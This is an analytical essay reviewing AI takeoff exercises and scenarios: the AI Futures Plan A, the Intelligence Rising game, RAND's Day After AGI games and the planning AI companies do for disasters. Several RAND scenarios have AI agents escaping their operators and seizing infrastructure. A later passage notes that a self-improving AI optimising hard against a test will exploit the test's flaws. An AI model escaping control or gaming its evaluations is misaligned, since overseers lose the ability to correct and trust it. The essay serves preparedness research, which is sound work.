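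A reader of the announcement pointed out that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies, even though its voters are alarmed and candidates are competing to offer dramatic solutions. The reader doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. This is a good objection by the project's own standard, because a powerful actor in the story has an obvious incentive and doesn't act on it.

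Others wanted stricter limits. One critic feared that researchers would discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which would make control of data centres useless, and wanted restrictions on publishing AI research. Plan A instead makes research public so that outsiders can check it. Its defenders answered that the plan does slow work on algorithms, and that if only American and Chinese inspectors knew of such an algorithm, both governments could run it in secret. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supported openness on the grounds that people could learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them.

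In *AI #176 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed reading Plan A and taking it seriously, but did not endorse all of its recommendations or predictions. A member of the team that built the website called it the best plan anyone had written up in such detail, but not the best plan they had seen.

### Can the project test its own plan?

The project has found faults in its own plan. Before publication, it noticed that the verification technology was missing, and within a month of publication Kokotajlo said the plan neglected domestic regulation. But the same people chose the policy, decided how China would react and judged whether that reaction was believable. DeWeerd's complaint about scenarios that make a favoured weapon look good applies here, even if everyone involved is sincere.

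The comparison with other plans is also uneven. Plan A's main rival is Plan S, a much longer shutdown of AI development. One author said in the AI Futures Project's discussion with readers that Plan S might even be better, yet the scenario covers it in less detail and stops before reaching a definite outcome. Readers can't tell whether Plan S would survive the scrutiny Plan A received, and Plan A will naturally seem more realistic because it has 13 years of worked-out detail.

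The exercise doesn't fill this gap yet. Humans won easily in a variant close to Plan A, where the roles assumed a worried and capable American government. This gives some support to the claim that the plan would work under such a government, but it isn't evidence that such a government will exist. A tougher test would give the roles of China and the AI companies to outsiders who want to break the deal, with a facilitator from another organisation and an agreed definition of failure. Playing Plan S under the same rules would also help.

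The testers should also vary the starting date. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that, without a slowdown, he expected superintelligence to arrive before 2030, which was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. If Kokotajlo is right, a pause that begins in 2029 might come too late.

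## Intelligence Rising and RAND's Day After AGI games

Most public accounts of the AI Futures exercise come from one player describing one session, but two other groups have written up whole series of games. In 2017, researchers in Oxford and Cambridge started the role-play that became Intelligence Rising, which a British charity now manages. In RAND's newer series, Day After AGI, players act as White House officials during an AI crisis. Some results recur in both series, which could mean that governments and companies really would behave that way, or only that the designers built the games to produce those results.

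### How Intelligence Rising works

The players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two big technology companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents two years. A team gets two policy actions per turn and can make them up freely, so one government might propose a treaty while the other blockades Taiwan. Each team also decides what its AI researchers will work on. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others', and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator works out the combined results of everyone's moves.

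Research follows a technology tree that the designers drew beforehand. One branch covers AI that understands language and the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Basic research at one level of a branch unlocks the next. New levels make new products possible, but many products also create problems, such as disinformation or unemployment, which lower a global stability score unless somebody deals with them. At the fourth and last level, a team can build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

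Each team also has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. When a move might fail, the facilitator considers the relevant scores and often rolls dice. For example, a government with a lot of cyber power has good odds of stealing a company's research. Dice usually decide the ending too. Each team that deploys the final technology rolls to see whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system spoils the outcome for everybody. If three teams deploy and each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is about 51%.

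### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. The evidence is what three facilitators observed, not measured outcomes, and the same three people helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in a session form after only 17 of the games. A fourth author, who wasn't a facilitator, gave them back their notes and had each of them list observations separately before they compared lists. This was a sensible precaution, although the three had been sharing lessons for years. Most of the findings are qualified with "usually" or "in quite a few games", and few come with a count.

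Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Existing groups, including university courses, student societies, think tanks and insurers, arranged the other 38. Four games were for AI companies, which the paper doesn't name. In at least ten games, most of the players already worked on developing or governing AI. Their expertise probably made the moves more realistic. But the players tended to be young, well educated, fairly affluent and from Europe or North America.

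When research is public, the companies almost always race. They poach each other's researchers and favour projects that will speed up further research. In most games governments join in by backing their own country's companies, and in a large minority they compete directly, often by taking over a company. Several teams often reach the final technology together on the last turn. In quite a few games, the side that is behind attacks to stop the leader from deploying it. The attack is often a cyberattack, but some games have ended in war, and a few involved nuclear weapons.

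Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final technology jointly, and usually at least one party broke it. The best endings came when governments recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Pausing before the last level also helped, though the paper calls such caution "perhaps less realistic".

Teams playing companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected their own safety research until the last moment. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the choice of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Many of these players were already worried about AI risk when they arrived, so one might have expected them to be unusually willing to wait.

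Players acting as the Chinese government tend to take safety at least as seriously as those acting as the American government, and to behave more predictably. Partly because of this, the facilitators have grown more accepting of China winning a race, provided that Western states keep their autonomy. This result deserves much less weight because most players were Western and less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, so their play shows how this group imagines China. They also had trouble switching from a president of one American party to a president of the other.

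The game also concentrates on tech giants and brings in start-ups only as outside shocks, even though start-ups were producing the best AI systems, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out. They had picked Microsoft largely because of its investment in OpenAI, and assumed the partnership would last.

### How RAND runs a Day After game

According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, its analysts used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to attacks on information systems. RAND now runs an AI version called Infinite Potential, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*.

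A session takes two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. In the standard version, they act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. The story is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the committee on the crisis, and the players discuss what it means, consider options from their staffs and recommend a course of action. The story then jumps forward, usually to a worse situation, and the players repeat the process. At the end, they look back at their original advice.

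RAND writes the crisis for both turns of a Day After game in advance, so the players can't start or win a race, and even a clever recommendation doesn't prevent the next disaster. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a clever treaty can change the rest of the game. Notetakers at RAND's games record what the players argued about, what they wanted to know and what they wished the government already had. Analysts then compare the notes from several sessions of the same scenario.

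By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Rich Girven, who reported these figures for the team, described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now mentions hundreds of simulations on its web page.

### Cyber Surprise

In this scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has a new AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse code, write it and fix security flaws in software. American spies have long used such flaws to access Chinese networks. Now those flaws are disappearing faster than anyone has seen before.

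Within a week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling cyber disruption just before a major typhoon, which threatens its communications and chip production. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

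RAND ran six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts and outside experts. Some sessions also included former senior national security officials. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports that the players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or to exploit the remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared that China was gaining a lasting advantage, and some thought this justified risking retaliation.

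The players also had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do, didn't know how advanced comparable American systems were, and never established who was behind the attacks. This makes their readiness to escalate more worrying, because sabotaging a Chinese system is a poor response if a third party carried out the attacks. It could be an even worse one if the system has escaped, because the United States would then need China's help.

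But the scenario pushes players hard towards acting quickly. In the set-up, access disappears by the day, which is a standard reason to strike early. Nobody played China, so nobody retaliated. The six sessions are decent evidence that American national security experts would feel this pressure in such a situation. They are much weaker evidence about whether the situation is likely, or what a real president would do after hearing the recommendation.

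### When nobody controls the AI

Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency scenario goes further. In its opening turn, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are seizing factories, and nobody knows their goals.

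RAND ran this exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. The sessions had 50 players in total: 7 current or former senior officials, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to act before any Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. Because a government can't easily mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, the players looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

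The players saw that the possible responses exclude one another, a useful finding that would hold even if only one group had seen it. They also found that Washington has no good way to shut down some connected machines without shutting down all of them. Two other results came from the scenario's design. The players worried about attribution because the scenario hid the culprit from them, and many thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the scenario had let the agents spread so far.

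RAND published a larger synthesis in 2026, covering 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. At 10 to 16 players a game, the total would be 260 to 416 players. The games used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. The synthesis describes the plans and capabilities that players thought governments would need before a period in which technical control, economic stability and public trust in institutions might collapse together. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games and shares a scenario with the synthesis, so some games may appear in both counts.

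Other 2026 reports deal with people misusing AI, which poses related problems of control for governments. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions in which players again struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond.

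European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per session. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed its developer. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on what the developer told them. They also hadn't agreed on when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing.

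Almost every RAND report concludes that governments need new capabilities and "playbooks", meaning plans written in advance. This conclusion is reasonable, but its repetition adds little because RAND tells its notetakers to listen for these needs. A better test would be to give half the groups a finished playbook and see whether they make better or faster decisions.

### A race built into the rules

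Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. They set technical progress faster than their own median estimates, so that players would leave thinking progress might be faster than they had expected. They describe the game as "implicitly zero sum", meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss. So when companies race and governments fall behind, the players are partly doing what the design encourages.

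Nationalisation is an even clearer case. One recurring pattern the paper lists is that China can take over its AI companies more easily than the United States can. But when the American team tries to nationalise its companies, the facilitator makes it pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. These checks may well be realistic, but the pattern comes from the facilitators' view of American politics, so another forty games would not add evidence for it.

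The scoring matters a lot. Suppose two teams each choose whether to race or hold back, and a designer considers two ways of awarding points.

| What the teams do | A team's points if only winning counts | A team's points if racing endangers everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | −10 |
| Both race | 4 | −6 |

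If only winning counts, a team does better by racing whatever its rival does. It scores 10 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival races. The other scoring system takes 10 points from both teams if either races. A team should then hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, scoring 5 instead of 0, and race only if it expects its rival to race, scoring −6 instead of −10. Racing is therefore no longer inevitable, and the result depends on whether the teams trust each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses the contest over AGI mathematically under several formulations and works out the likely actions and payoffs in each.

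Intelligence Rising has victory conditions for each team and conditions under which everybody loses. Whether players race therefore depends partly on how much they mind a shared loss, which has no consequences for them outside the game.

Broken agreements may also be weaker evidence about the players than they seem. After a treaty, the facilitator sometimes asks each party privately whether it will comply. If four parties have signed and each independently has an 80% chance of complying, the chance that at least one defects is about 59%. So we should expect "usually at least one defection" even from fairly trustworthy players. This is a problem for treaties with many members, but we can show it with arithmetic, without role-play.

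The games add no evidence of a race beyond whatever justified writing one into the rules. The rules may still be right, though. The designers made companies race because they thought real companies were racing, and their fast schedule turned out to be closer to reality than the slower one they believed in.

The results that no rule required are more informative. Facilitators presented China and its technology company as separate teams, yet their players spent most of their turns at the same table planning together. Players also refused to delay deployment when they had the option, though they may have done so only because the session was nearly over and they wanted to see what would happen.

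A RAND scenario in which players disagreed gives better evidence on why people race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has already reached it and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a big advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. All the players faced the same crisis, so the scenario alone can't explain the difference. Their disagreement suggests that the urge to race depends heavily on a belief in first-mover advantage, which could be mistaken.

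### Changes that would tell the difference

Designers can test whether a rule produces a result by running the game with and without that rule. They should change one thing at a time and assign groups to the versions at random.

| Recurring result | What in the design may cause it | Version that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | Each team has its own victory conditions | Score teams only on the shared outcome |
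| Teams deploy or attack on the last turn | They have no later turns to lose | Let a dice roll decide when the game ends |
| Governments react too late | They get two actions a turn and must invent their own policies | Give them more actions, or a list of policies |
| China nationalises companies more easily | Only the American team faces extra checks | Apply the same checks to both |
| Players in Cyber Surprise want to escalate | American access is vanishing and nobody plays China | Keep the access stable, or add a Chinese team that can retaliate |

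The designers of Intelligence Rising already made one such change in 2023, when they added a "Policy Tree" based on research into how to govern advanced AI. They left the games that used it out of the paper. Comparing games with and without it would help show whether governments in the game are slow because players run out of ideas. But players also knew much more about AI after ChatGPT appeared, so it would be better to run both versions in the same months.

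Shamir and colleagues' exercises include a change of this kind within each session. On the second turn, a rival to FlowGPT appears that is just as capable but has few safeguards, and anyone can download it. Governments could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but they have no similar way to control a model that people have already downloaded. However, every group met the two situations in the same order, so some of the difference in their responses could come from an hour's practice. Half the groups could start with the downloadable model to test for this.

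A handful of games isn't enough to show whether a change in the rules affects how often companies race. If companies raced in nine out of ten games under one set of rules and five out of ten under another, a gap at least that large would still turn up by chance about one time in seven. With the same rates in 43 games split between the two versions, it would happen less than one time in a hundred. Intelligence Rising has therefore been played enough times that its designers could have answered such a question if they had set out to. Someone would also have to define a race beforehand and count the games in which one occurred.

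As in the AI Futures exercise, rulings can reflect the facilitators' own views of AI, and the same three people made them in all 43 games. To test for this, two facilitators could rule separately on the same written moves without knowing which version of the game they came from. If one regularly rules that a move leads to war and the other that it leads to a diplomatic protest, the wars depend more on the facilitator than on the players.

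RAND has also built games mainly about strategy between countries. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one in which national leaders have to develop AGI and fit it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The game covers more than the race to AGI, since a country could win that race and then handle the technology badly. The paper draws lessons about how nations might behave and about how to design such a game. Other groups would benefit from separating the two as well, because lessons about a game's design are often the reason to doubt its lessons about nations.

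A newer game, Breakwater, comes closest to testing the incentive directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when competitors would attack a rival's AI programme to slow it down, and how their beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they take. It offers only initial observations and hypotheses so far. Researchers could test the hypotheses by telling some groups that AGI is probably two years away and others that it is probably ten, while keeping everything else the same. If the ten-year groups attack just as often, short timelines aren't driving the attacks.

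## Scenario exercises inside AI companies

In a real takeoff, the heads and boards of AI companies would probably make the first decisions, since they would see the evidence before anyone else. Some employees of these companies have played the AI Futures exercise and Intelligence Rising, but the companies have said very little about what they rehearse internally. The public record is mainly a research question from Anthropic, one news report about executives, a short statement from OpenAI and a passing mention of exercises in a safety policy.

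### The fire drill

Jack Clark, the writer of Tech Tales, heads the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic. In its May 2026 agenda, the institute asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, and what kind of tabletop exercise "actually tests the decision-making of lab leadership, boards, and governments" (Anthropic, 2026). Most existing games instead show how an analyst or a student behaves when playing a chief executive, and a real chief executive might behave differently.

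Anthropic asked how to design a fire drill but did not answer the question. Its agenda also covers how to measure the speed of AI research, where anyone could intervene to slow an intelligence explosion, and whether companies or governments should hold that power. Designing a drill would require at least provisional answers to all of these questions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* remarked that labs don't draw up fire drills for problems they think are decades away. That is a fair inference about Anthropic's timelines, but the company had only asked how to draw one up.

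No public report up to early December 2026 appears to describe such a drill taking place, though one may have happened in private. Later in the year, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still listed war games about an intelligence explosion among the things governments should consider. Its co-authors include Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper's examples are Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures exercise and RAND's Cyber Surprise, none of which comes from an AI company.

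### Rehearsing the aftermath of a disaster

*AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios story from October that the website Ya Libnan reprinted, describes top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies privately working through a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. AI agents might escape from an internal test, or a person might misuse a public model. Much of the planning concerned Congress. The executives expected no regulation to pass before a disaster, but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after one.

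OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) reports that the company's safety policy includes "incident readiness exercises". Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes an exercise that companies and the government held together, about a cyberattack involving a critical AI system.

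This evidence is thin because Axios named none of the executives and described no particular session. Outsiders can't tell whether the planning involves role-play with a facilitator or just a series of meetings. NDTV's report and Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* add little because both retell the Axios story. Digital Trends also gets part of it wrong, reporting that rogue AI agents hit South Korean banks when Axios had described a hacker who used AI tools against the country's financial firms. Many insiders also told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, which means by October 2027, but that forecast will be hard to score unless someone defines "major".

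Preparing for an incident is different from exploring a takeoff. If an attacker used a company's model to shut down a payment network, everyone would know that something had gone wrong, and the company would have to limit the damage and decide what to tell Congress. The model would not become more capable during the crisis. In a takeoff, there may be no visible problem. Research might be going three times as fast as it did in spring, with revenue up, when the company has to decide whether to let its newest model design the next one. A company could handle the payment network attack well and still go through a takeoff without ever making a decision. Nothing in the Axios story suggests that the executives' scenarios include AI that improves itself.

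### Scenarios that company staff have written

Company staff have been more open about takeoff in writing. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) to set out what the company would need to do for superhuman AI to go well. He makes several assumptions that he considers uncertain but plausible enough to plan for. He assumes that AI able to replace people in any remote job, including AI research, is possible and would probably arrive this decade, and that it could lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. He also assumes that careless deployment could be extremely destructive, and that alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems improve.

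Bowman's plan has three chapters. The company first prepares, then gets roughly human-level AI to do much of the remaining safety research, and finally lives with AI that is broadly superhuman. He lists no tasks for the final chapter because he expects the company to have made its most important decisions by then. He uses this path to work out which safety research should come first, without saying how likely it is compared with others. He stresses that the plan isn't a company commitment and that most of his colleagues would disagree with some of it.

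*The Checklist* also contains a small scenario exercise, the "LeCun Test", named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In it, another company adopts Anthropic's safety policy and puts someone in charge of it who thinks the worries behind it are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, that company should still behave safely, or at least fail where everyone can see it. This test is much harder to pass than one in which the people who wrote the policy also apply it.

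In June 2026 the company itself published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Clark, which describes three futures:

- Progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. Today's AI still spreads through the economy.
- AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people continue to set research directions and judge the results.
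- AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace depends mainly on computing power.

All three scenarios start from the measured speed-up in AI development and differ in whether it continues and how far it goes. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely, because no capability they can measure has levelled off. They say the evidence suggests we are heading for the scenario in which people still set the direction.

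In that future, overall speed would still be limited by the steps that nobody has sped up, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people do a fraction h of the original work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process can go at most 1/h times faster, or 20 times faster when h is 5%. The essay imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much. Unless people also get faster at their part, h can be at most 1% for a 100-fold increase and 0.1% for a 1,000-fold increase. Elsewhere the essay supposes that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, which fits only the low end, around 100-fold. A company that reached 1,000-fold would already be very close to full automation.

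Full automation would require AI to choose research directions well. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when its own researchers had gone off course. Another copy of its AI, given the outcome of each session, rated the newest model's next step above the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' steps higher only about 20% of the time.

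Clark seems to expect more than the essay predicts. A month earlier, he told Axios there was a better than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. The two views are compatible if human direction is a stage lasting a couple of years, though the essay presents it as a separate future.

Anthropic uses the three futures to argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. The company expects it would pause if other leading developers also paused and everyone could verify it.

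Google DeepMind's researchers have been more reluctant to predict a single future. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes by which AI might get from the level of an ordinary person to superintelligence. It sets a very high bar for superintelligence, defining it as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Developers might continue to scale up today's methods, discover fundamentally new ones, combine many AIs into groups that are smarter than their members, or use AI to improve AI. These routes can run in parallel, and gains on one could multiply gains on another.

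The scaling route assumes that recent trends continue. Each year, hardware gets about 1.5 times better for the money, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10, so a decade of such growth would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. They don't say which route is most likely, and they think only scaling has enough history to extrapolate from. AI improving AI could stall without a reliable test of whether each new system is better, because a system that optimises hard for a test will find the test's flaws. Genewein and colleagues use the routes to produce a list of research questions, many about measurement.

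The list of routes could also help someone design a drill, because a takeoff would look different on each route. For example, if a large group of fairly ordinary agents became superintelligent together, the test scores of the individual models wouldn't show it.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity starts from failure and works backwards to possible causes, including misuse, loss of control to AI, and a few people gaining too much power. If AI turns out badly, the researcher guesses it will be a "hot mess" with many causes and no single decisive event. The researcher also warns that a remedy for one failure can make another worse. For example, restricting the best models to a few trusted organisations makes misuse harder but concentrates power. So if every drill ended with a rogue AI, the players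 would learn to centralise control and might never notice the danger of concentrating power.

### How far insiders share these expectations

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

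They agreed much less about how it would happen. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. In sixteen interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios, but a PhD student said academics who raise them risk looking like crackpots. Each group may therefore hear too little disagreement.

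The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom about six in seven declined or didn't reply, and they recruited many of the 25 participants through papers and workshops on related subjects. One of their figures is also unclear. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems increasingly to themselves, but in the results section, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer about companies expected them to do this.

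More insiders have since gone public. In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But a petition doesn't show how many colleagues refused to sign.

### Do the scenarios serve the companies?

Some critics suspect that frightening scenarios are good for business. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that portraying AI as immensely powerful suggests only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, published *When AI builds itself* as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also said answering to investors gives companies a reason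 to exaggerate.

Insiders reply that their warnings are sincere. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, writing "This is not a marketing stunt". Coxon said that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that prominent researchers had voiced similar fears for years, long before AI companies had shares to sell. An opinion piece, Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat*, points out that Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding a powerful model from general release. It concludes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is probably sincere and that the company benefits anyway.

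These replies are fairly convincing evidence of sincerity, but a sincere author can still write a scenario that suits their employer. Bowman says that staying close to the frontier, within safety limits, is perhaps Anthropic's top priority in his first chapter. *When AI builds itself* plays down the stall, probably the least attractive of its futures to investors, and argues that a pause by one company would accomplish much less than a joint one. Each position has serious arguments for it, and METR's later measurements at Anthropic support the essay's view that AI is speeding up research. But someone outside the company should check the reasoning when the responsible course is so often also the profitable one.

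### What a useful drill would have to specify

*When AI builds itself* says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The organisers of a fire drill would have to settle the same questions and decide who sees the results.

*All the labs AI safety plans*, a LessWrong comparison of company policies in 2025, describes who formally decides on high-risk cases. Anthropic sent them to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company working for humanity's benefit. Google DeepMind used internal councils, and OpenAI had an advisory group that reported to company leaders and a board committee. In a drill, these people should play themselves, with only the information their staff could really give them in time.

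Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay as high as historical data suggest and no other bottleneck appears. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, so a board that met every three months would face two and a half years' worth at each meeting. The organisers could call an emergency meeting without warning and measure how long it takes to gather enough members for a vote.

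Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research that AI produces, how quickly algorithms improve, and incidents involving AI that companies use internally. Choosing thresholds for these signals is harder. A forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about.

Any threshold will also cause false alarms. Suppose an intelligence explosion is starting in one of every twenty quarters, and the signal goes off in 90% of those quarters but also in 10% of the others. The chance that an alarm is real is then 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. A drill should therefore include rounds in which the acceleration is a measurement error, because otherwise the players will know that the right answer is always to stop.

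A drill could show whether a company's leaders would stop even if a rival two months behind refused to. The Intelligence Rising facilitators offered teams the chance to delay deployment, and no team took it. A real company would have even more to lose by delaying. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reviews a critic's complaints, including that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when it can't show that the risk is under control. Amodei answered the critic with a list of decisions that had been costly for the company, including the delay of a model.

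Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had halted development over safety concerns and resumed after adding new safeguards. The organisers could start from those cases and ask who gave the order, how long it took to carry out, and who judged the safeguards good enough. They should also have engineers actually shut down a small research job, since doing so may reveal obstacles that nobody had noticed. The leaders should have to manage part of the session without AI advice, because the model they would normally consult might be the one they are worried about.

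**Who sees the results.** If the company runs the drill, grades it and keeps the results private, outsiders will learn only that it took place. An independent auditor could agree with the company in advance on what counts as failure, watch the session and report to the board and the government. To pass Bowman's LeCun Test, the procedure should work even when a sceptic is in charge, so the auditor could repeat the drill with a chief executive who thinks it is a waste of time. The company could then publish the decisions, how long each one took and which steps failed, leaving out technical details that would help a rival.

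## How stories and scenarios change what people expect

People who write takeoff scenarios usually want to change what their readers believe or do. Researchers have begun to measure whether texts about AI have that effect, but most of their experiments concern AI risk in general. Only two deal with subjects close to takeoff. One varied when AI that threatens jobs would arrive, and the other, which was very small, described a Chinese AI that was rapidly improving itself. Neither had people read a whole scenario like AI 2027, so researchers can only infer the effect of a long, dated story from experiments with shorter texts.

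### Experiments on readers

The largest experiments are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about existential risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was not significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses.

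Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they didn't lower the ratings. So the headlines seem to make people worry about extinction without making them worry less about existing harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions might still be distracted. Survey respondents can worry about both, but officials with a fixed budget have to cut something else to spend more on extinction risk.

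Takeoff scenarios often stress how soon change will come. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment on 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who tested whether a near date alarms people. Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. Nearer dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three texts raised concern about unemployment but didn't change which policies people wanted.

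Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because people found it more credible. (The same press release says shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with this.) If credibility is the explanation, a near date makes the danger more urgent but the person warning about it less believable, and the two effects may cancel out. But the survey took place in March 2024, and people may find near dates easier to believe now.

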